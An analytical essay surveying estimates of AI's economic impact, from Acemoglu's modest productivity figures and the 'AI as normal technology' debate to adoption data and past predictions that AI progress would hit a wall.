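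The estimate also assumes that AI will not be much better than the systems in the experiments. The customer-support assistant and the version of ChatGPT in the writing study were in use by early 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tried to correct for this. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by a further 8%. The paper extends this trend to a productivity gain of 175% per task. Putting that figure into Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain of about 20%.

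That total is much too high, for two reasons. First, the calculation multiplies only three numbers, the 19.9% of tasks that are exposed, the 175% and a labour share of 57%, which implies that firms will automate every exposed task. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% brings the result down to 4.6%. Second, the calculation uses a productivity gain in place of a cost saving. Someone who gets 175% more done in an hour needs 36% of the time for the same job, a saving of 64%. With both corrections, the formula gives 1.7%, about two and a half times Acemoglu's estimate but still modest.

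### Larger estimates and Acemoglu's answer

Anthropic has estimated from usage data for its Claude models that AI could add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 points. The two estimates use the same framework but different evidence. People mostly bring Claude the tasks it does well, so its usage data probably overstate what AI would save on an average task. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high number.

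Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) were more cautious. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, they modelled three possible paths to 2030 instead of making one forecast.

| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of cases in which AI is used | TFP gain over six years | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.7% | AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth and 0.1 points to unemployment |
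| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 3.1% | GDP rises by 8% and employment in cognitive work falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 13.4% | GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's calculation and reaches his ten-year gain in six years. The extreme scenario assumes that AI can do two and a half times as much work as in the modest one, that firms use it three times as widely, and that it cuts the cost of each task by about 55% instead of 26%. Korinek and his colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose median answers matched the substantial scenario.

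Acemoglu did not raise his estimate in 2026. In June he still told Lichtenberg that AI would raise TFP by roughly 0.55%, automate about 5% of tasks and increase GDP by 1% to 1.5%. In July he explained the 5% figure in an essay for The Humanist Review, a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). In the essay, he wrote that he had expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive work, about 20% of the total, by the end of the 2020s. Judging by electricity, computers and computer vision, he thought firms would actually automate about a quarter of that within ten years.

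In the essay, Acemoglu concedes that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, but he argues that few applications have appeared that firms can easily adopt and that transform how they produce things. He compares AI with speech recognition, which he has relied on since 1997, when an injury to both arms left him unable to type. The program he bought that year, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, was already about 95% accurate. Over the next two decades the technology kept improving, but consumers gained very little because one owner of the program went bankrupt and the next turned to medical and business customers.

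The concession matters because Acemoglu based the 20% on what he thought models would be able to do, so if they can do more, the exposed share should rise. But doubling it to 40% would still give a gain of only 1.3%, so he could have badly underestimated capability and still be right that the effect is modest. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he does not think is near. His estimate is therefore most likely to be too low if a model can do whole jobs, including the parts that need judgement and dealing with people.

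### Productivity, profits and employment so far

American productivity figures seemed to show more benefit from AI at the start of 2026 than they do now. In February, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He thought companies were finishing a period of investing in AI and starting to benefit from it, though he acknowledges that the data are noisy. Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that helps businesses adopt AI. In March, the economist Alex Imas also concluded, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI.

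The latest figures are weaker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is still above the 1.4% average, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years and shows no sign of having accelerated during 2026.

US GDP grew quickly in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment from the AI build-out, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody later does useful work with it. This growth therefore reflects how much companies are spending on AI, and is weak evidence of whether AI makes its users more productive.

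Company surveys fit Acemoglu's view fairly well. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. A year earlier, 88% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations regularly used AI for at least one business function, according to the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*. But profit is an imperfect measure, because if every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them all to cut prices, which would benefit customers but leave profits unchanged.

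Employment is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson found that hiring fell about 16% in fields that AI affects, but The Decoder points out that technology companies had overhired in earlier years and were cutting back anyway. Workers' share of the national income has also fallen, to 49.6% in the third quarter, counting pay and benefits, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Automation would have this effect, but so would anything else that raises profits faster than wages.

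Acemoglu's productivity estimate could be right even if AI caused large job losses. He has long argued that a machine can replace a worker while being only slightly cheaper. If AI took over a tenth of all work for 5% less than the people it replaced, the economy would save only 0.5%, but many people would need new jobs.

One or two years of data cannot settle Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, because productivity growth ordinarily fluctuates by much more than the effect he estimates. The 0.6-point difference between Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 and the latest one is about nine times what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year. Suppose productivity growth varies randomly around its trend by about one percentage point a year. A two-year average would then typically be off by 0.7 points, and a ten-year average by 0.3. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by 0.6 points a year, so two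 years of data would be too little to distinguish them, but ten would probably be enough. Distinguishing Acemoglu's estimate from no effect would take more than two centuries of data.

Weak early productivity figures do not rule out a large effect from AI. Measured productivity can fall at first, while firms spend money on reorganising and training, and rise only later, a pattern Brynjolfsson calls the "productivity J-curve". Researchers could test Acemoglu's estimate sooner than national statistics allow by directly measuring its inputs, such as how much work firms give to AI and how much they save on that work.

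### What economists now forecast

In late 2025, the Kent Clark Center asked panels of leading economists whether AI would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The centre weighted each answer by the economist's confidence in it.

| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
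| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Acemoglu was among the few who disagreed. But slightly more than half of each panel did not say that AI would raise growth substantially, so his position is less isolated than the bottom row suggests. The question did not define "substantial", which makes the answers hard to compare with his figure. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, over seven times Acemoglu's estimate. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago also expected substantial gains, and thought the official figures would probably understate them at first.

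In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4% to 5% as a much more reasonable baseline. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, has suggested 10% to 15%.

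Growth of 4% to 5% is modest only by comparison with Amodei's forecast. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 14 years at 5%. If Moll and Imas are right, AI will add far more than Acemoglu expects, though all three doubt that it will transform the economy within a few years.

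## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Acemoglu's estimate is small because he expects AI to take over few tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter far more in the end, but think its large effects will take decades to arrive. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under their control, and expect it to spread through the economy as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

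### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and diffusion, the spread of those products. In a 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages and compared them with the arrival of electricity.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software engineering | What slows it |
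|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists worked out the principles of electromagnetism | Laboratories train better models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Engineers built electrical machines | Companies turn models into coding agents | Testing in the real world, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Owners swapped the steam engine for electric power | Engineers learn how to direct and check agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
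| Adaptation | Owners rebuilt factories around the production line | Hardly begun | Organisations, institutions and law |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the engine with electric power but kept everything else the same gained little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could power machines anywhere in the building, so the large gains came only after owners rearranged the whole factory and changed how they hired and trained workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, this took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station. If AI follows the same pattern, a firm that replaces one clerk with an AI agent and changes nothing else should expect little benefit.

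Self-driving cars show how the risk of mistakes can slow innovation. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, because losing a practice game harms no one. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in harder conditions and so collect more useful data. But each round puts people at risk, so developers could expand the loop only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder version of this problem for agents that book travel or serve customers, since their mistakes cost money.

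AI spreads most slowly where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individual outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool from the company Epic, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. If a tool can pass its tests this way, hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

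Even where errors do little harm, people take time to change their habits. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. But most people used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption was still faster than for personal computers, which had reached only 20% after three years, though a computer cost far more to try than a free chatbot does.

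### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor see some limits on AI research as well, but say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In a guide to the essay, published the next month in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that people should not become more sympathetic to their view because of a weak model, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough. They do not consider themselves AI sceptics, and place their expectations about jobs towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists. Their thesis therefore supports the modest-effects claim for the next several years, but not for the long run.

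The thesis that AI is a normal technology is hard to test, since no new model can count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it almost tautological, because its core is an account of how technology comes to affect society rather than a list of forecasts. They did say that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. They also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those two predictions are about capability, so better models could prove them wrong.

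Software engineering is a hard case for the thesis, because coding agents are very capable, engineers have adopted them quickly and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that the team has checked and can take responsibility for. AI has mainly sped up the writing. A study of 100,000 developers found that agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

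Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers could release at most 50% more, so a 30% increase is already more than halfway to the limit. The limit will rise only if AI also speeds up the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone will not do this, partly because societies can choose to hold people responsible for what they ship. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a firm that trusts agents to check each other's work could undercut one that pays people to do it. For now, they are right that engineers have kept their jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that their employment is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

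By 2026 Narayanan had attached a condition to the thesis. He told researchers in a lecture that it holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that build better ones in turn. He doubted that even this would put everyone out of work, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Few sceptics would agree with his claim in the same lecture that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as people gradually remove those obstacles.

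### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. It replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mainly by Scott Alexander. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes many of the same points with newer evidence.

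Alexander first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks AI spreads this easily because it is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal.

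Narayanan and Kapoor answered that diffusion depends on how long people use AI and for what, not just on whether they have access to it or have tried it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the results of such surveys depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded, so neither number is strong evidence on its own.

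Alexander also doubts that hours of use measure importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a government official could get a trade policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a fair point about influence. Hours of use do not limit the time saved either, since someone who finishes a ten-hour task in one hour with AI saves nine. But the 2024 figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite imply a much smaller average saving of about 15 minutes for each hour of use, because the estimated gain in labour productivity is only a quarter of the share of hours spent using AI.

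The second objection is that AI can speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so they can use each new one for AI research immediately. If that research produces much more capable systems, those systems could help everyone else overcome the obstacles to adoption, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape or working out how to refit factories.

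Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. Clinical trials, the bottleneck in drug development, often take 10 to 15 years. The two sides may each be right about a different delay. Suppose a hospital needs two years to install and learn a new system and four more to test it on patients. AI that did the installation and training instantly would cut the wait from six years to four. It could shorten the testing only by persuading regulators to accept less of it, or by predicting the results well enough to make some of it unnecessary.

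The strongest form of the AI Futures Project's argument requires agents that can replace AI researchers, and there is little evidence yet that they can. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two questions that researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and models have improved since.

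The third objection is to the comparison with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two decades of work on self-driving cars as a sign of how slowly AI must learn in the real world. Alexander points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the delay may only reflect how much data current AI needs. A future system might need less than a person does. He also accepts that progress will be continuous, but says it could still be far too fast to handle.

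Electricity is a good guide to the effects of today's AI, but would become a poor one if AI could do everything a remote employee does. An electric motor supplied power but could not redesign the factory, so people had to spend decades working out how to use it. Firms face a similar problem with AI that does one part of a job. The problem would be much smaller with AI that could do all of a remote employee's work, because firms already know how to take on employees, and the AI could also help with the reorganisation. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, traces the disagreement to much the same question of how capable AI will become. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply around the time that AI automates AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth.

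### Richard Hanania's question

In November 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania, who also regards AI as a normal technology, wrote two essays on why so little has changed. In the first, he separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He says those who made the first prediction have "clearly been correct", and that critics have often said AI couldn't do something shortly before it did. He finds this "even more puzzling" because he sees no matching growth, job losses or radical changes to daily life, and asks how much longer everyone has to wait.

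A critic writing as Mouthy Infidel objected that several measures of AI capability, including METR's, have grown exponentially, and that extending these trends suggests a transformation soon. In his second essay, Hanania replied that people who share his view prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or catastrophe listen to people in the AI industry. He also reproduced a chart from an article by the technology writer Ramez Naam and took it as a sign that graphs of capability can mislead.

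Narayanan's own research provides good evidence for that concern. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The usual benchmarks would give a score of 70% both to an agent that does the same 70 tasks out of 100 correctly every time and to one that fails at random on 30% of attempts at any task. A firm can give the first agent those 70 tasks. If it relies on the second for one job a day, it has about a one in six chance (0.7⁵) of getting through a five-day week without an error.

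But Mouthy Infidel's objection is about where the trend leads, so the lack of large effects today does not answer it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy once it can do whole jobs would also expect little change before then. Hanania would need a reason to think that the trend will stop before AI reaches that point or that the effects will be small even afterwards. Market indicators do not clearly provide one. Investors have paid very high prices for AI companies, which suggests they expect enormous profits, unless the prices are a bubble.

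### How far AI has spread

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

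The AI Futures Project can point out that half of all employees have used AI at work within four years of ChatGPT's release. The share of workers using AI is also twice the share of firms using it. This may be because people started using AI without waiting for their employers, but the gap could also arise because large firms adopt more and employ more people. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that only three in ten of the employees who have used AI at work do so daily. If each daily user spent one hour in eight working with AI, and everyone else's use were negligible, AI would play a part in 2% of working hours, which is within the range they cited for 2024. On these figures, AI has reached people quickly but occupies little of their working time, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicted.

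Driverless cars show that a technology in a regulated field can work well and still be little used. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to a company analysis described in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). They give more than half a million rides a week, which is a real business but amounts to only about one weekly ride for every 680 Americans.

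On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. A human driver who did the same would at most lose their own licence, but all of Waymo's cars run similar software, so a fault in a few can take the whole fleet off a type of road. A good average safety record is therefore not enough to make adoption fast.

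The industry's history also counts against Alexander's claim that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture and that Uber had to sell it. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, which now leads. Alexander's claim fits office software better, because no regulator has to approve a chatbot before an employee uses it, and a software company doesn't have to build more cars to serve more customers.

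### Slow diffusion or low usefulness

People may rarely use AI because they have not learned how, or because they tried it and it did not help enough. Narayanan takes the second explanation seriously, suggesting that people who deploy AI without much success may know something about its practical limits that the AI industry does not. He reports that their most common concern is reliability.

Surveys that follow the same workers for several years could help to show whether the main obstacle is diffusion or usefulness. If it is diffusion, people who start using AI should keep using it and give it more of their work each year, even if the model doesn't change. If it is usefulness, many will try AI and give up, and regular use will grow mainly when better models arrive. Gallup's totals cannot distinguish these cases, because a rising number of occasional users is consistent with either a growing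 core of committed users or a steady stream of people who lose interest.

Researchers can also study what happens when a company removes an obstacle instead of waiting for people to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. AI as Normal Technology reported that their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select them automatically. The low figure was therefore weak evidence about whether the models were useful. The rise does not prove that they are useful, though, because ChatGPT was now making the choice. A stronger test would be to let people switch off automatic selection after a month and count how many did.

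In software engineering, developers who were already using agents produced eight times as much code but only 30% more releases, so slow uptake cannot explain the gap. Teams may not have reorganised yet, in which case releases should keep rising even with the same models. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, deciding and checking are a lasting limit, releases should level off until AI can do more of that work or firms accept less of it.

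New firms may offer the clearest evidence, since they have no old routines to change. An accounting practice founded around AI can design every job for it, as the owner of a new factory could design the building for electric power. If AI is already very useful and established firms are just slow to adapt, such practices should serve more clients per employee at the same quality and take business from older rivals. If they have the same tools and skilled staff but still do no better, the problem is more likely to be the AI or the rules that apply to every firm in the field.

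## Predictions from 2022 to 2026 that progress would hit a wall

Predictions that AI will stop improving are older than ChatGPT. Gary Marcus made the best-known one in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). Others followed in late 2024, when the newest large models disappointed their makers; after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025; and with a Stanford report in November 2026. Most of the people who made these predictions had found a real limit on one way of improving models, but mistook it for a limit on what AI could do.

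### Gary Marcus and scaling laws

Marcus was arguing against the idea that developers could reach trustworthy AI just by building larger models. The idea drew support from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known ones in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word of text it had not seen. The error fell smoothly as training compute (C) rose, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05.

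With an exponent that small, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again, and halving the error takes about a million times the original compute. If the first training run costs $1 million, the second costs $10 million and the third $100 million, and each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same 11%. A scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns, so finding them does not show that the law has broken down.

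A scaling law also doesn't predict how useful a lower error will be in practice. If one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, a model that learns to add perfectly will barely reduce its average error, although it has gained a useful skill. A model's error can also fall because it gets better at imitating style, even if it gets no better at anything a buyer wants.

Marcus similarly objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. He also pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and cited research in which larger models did little better at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He argued that this was because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, recognises patterns and so fails on cases unlike its training data. When he and a colleague gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to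 a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which follows explicit rules as ordinary software does. He cited a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise it. A purely rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

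Marcus wrote in his essay that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a fair account of much of it, and nobody has refuted that part. But he also suggested that returns were already diminishing, which was a poor guide to the next few years. His proposed remedy, combining neural networks with explicit rules, has held up better. Today's agents constantly write and run ordinary programs, which is one way to combine the two, though the network still decides which programs to write.

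### The supply of text and the disappointing models of 2024

Larger models also need more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers get the most from their compute if they increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. They described the error as

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text, and E, A and B are constants. If the text runs out, D stops growing. A larger model can then shrink only the middle term, and the error can never fall below E + B/D^0.28. This is a real wall, but only for prediction error on that kind of text.

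Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They put that stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for quality and for using the same text more than once.

The dates are less uncertain than the stock because demand grows so fast. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest training set doubled every year, it would reach 300 trillion in 2028. A stock of 1,000 trillion, more than three times as much, would delay the date by less than two years.

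In November 2024 several news organisations reported that pretraining was producing smaller improvements. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

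The reports were right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. But in its announcement, OpenAI also compared it with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and o3-mini 87%. It was a mistake to infer from the disappointing large models that AI had stopped improving, because progress had continued in models trained to reason.

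### How models kept improving

The gain in reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, collects many attempts at each, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an unusually clear example in January 2025. It applied only reinforcement learning to a model that had finished pretraining, and the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek added no new human text, so a shortage of text could not have prevented the improvement.

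Models trained this way learn to write long chains of reasoning, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Developers can therefore improve an answer by using more test-time compute, without changing the model. The returns diminish here as well. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed that accuracy rose by roughly equal amounts each time the compute per question was multiplied by the same factor. But developers had hardly used the method before, so they could start with the gains that required the least compute.

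Synthetic data, which models produce, can partly replace human text. One model writes many solutions to a problem, a program discards those that fail, and the next model trains on the rest. Without good filtering, the next model would learn the mistakes too. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in 2026 that purely synthetic data could not yet replace real data in pretraining, but that mixing the two could make training five to ten times faster, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* quotes the same survey on "peak data" and suggests that capability may be approaching a structural ceiling. The survey's figures support only the narrower claim that public human text is limited.

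Developers also improved the software around the model. An agent can test its code and try again. It can also search files and keep notes, so it can work on a program far too long for the model to process at once.

In the figures Raffel cites, spending grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, which together multiply effective compute by about 14 a year. As a rough estimate, if spending stopped growing, better methods alone would still deliver about 40% of the current pace (log 2.8 ÷ log 14), assuming each equal step in ability takes the same multiple of effective compute. Progress would slow severely but not plateau. The slowdown could be worse in practice, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

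### "A Bear Case" and the reaction to GPT-5

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis published a more careful sceptical forecast, *A Bear Case*, on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected models to keep scoring better on tests but gain little general intelligence, because their uneven abilities cover particular tasks close to their training data rather than whole fields. Ruthenis did not expect pretraining to plateau as such.

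Ruthenis gave two reasons why models seem cleverer than they are. Benchmark problems have few of the complications of real work. And when people brainstorm with a model, they pick out its good ideas and ignore the rest, so they supply much of the judgement themselves. Ruthenis also thought that models go wrong once a task moves far from anything they have memorised.

| What Ruthenis expected | By when | Outcome |
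|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2025 | Too optimistic. The best models could then solve about 40% of its main set |
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | GPT-5's release | Wrong on tests of programming and mathematics |
| Models with 1,000 and 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute will bring only subtle improvements | 2029 | Open. OpenAI released a GPT-6 in 2026, but almost certainly with far less compute than that |
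| Reinforcement learning will not meaningfully help outside fields where answers are easy to check | Mostly clear by the end of 2025 | Partly right. The largest gains have been in mathematics and programming |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | No date | Wrong for mathematics by 2026 |
| Current methods will not produce AGI | The 2030s | Not yet due |

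Although Ruthenis was sceptical about AI progress, the FrontierMath forecast was too optimistic. Ruthenis considered the test "not that difficult" and did not think beating it would mean much. Ruthenis was also clearer than most sceptics about what would prompt a change of mind, and said that AI solving mathematics in general might invalidate the other predictions.

The GPT-5 prediction can be checked against OpenAI's own results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. GPT-4o, an improved version of GPT-4, scored 31%, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 75%. GPT-5 therefore gained about five times as much over GPT-4.5 as GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4o. Ruthenis, who had already expected OpenAI to assemble GPT-5 from existing parts, could reply that the gain came from reasoning and not from a larger pretraining run. That reply would defend the argument about pretraining, but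 not the prediction about GPT-5.

The same figures help to explain why so many people found GPT-5 disappointing. OpenAI had released another reasoning model, o3, four months earlier, and it scored 69%. GPT-5 was a gain of six points for people who had been using o3, but of more than forty for those who had last tried GPT-4. Frequent releases make steady progress look slow because each model improves less on the one before. If ability doubles every six months, a model released two years after its predecessor is sixteen times as capable, but one released after three months is only 1.4 times as capable.

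GPT-5 was also a weak test of scaling. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning gave larger gains per unit of compute at the time. Newport asked that month whether AI would get much better, but GPT-5's performance was little evidence of what a larger training run would have achieved.

Ruthenis's doubts about benchmarks have held up better than the forecast for GPT-5. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside the two companies. The tasks the models could handle there were much shorter than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence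 against assuming that benchmark results carry over to office work, but it isn't evidence of a plateau, because the tasks were still getting longer.

### The Stanford report of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, chaired the 12-person panel for its third report, which came out on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the previous five years but thinks scaling is running into limits. Constantin describes two limits, a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models.

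Neither limit led the panel to predict that AI would stop improving. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning time. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main findings, the last of which is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. The panel says that if this pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. A reader who saw only the news headline, that scaling was "running out of road", could easily have thought the panel expected progress to stop.

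Five days earlier, METR had published evidence that progress was speeding up at Anthropic, after spending 11 weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. The finding shows that progress can accelerate without a matching acceleration in compute, the input that the AI100 panel considered too expensive. Compute was still growing, however, and Anthropic may still have needed that growth.

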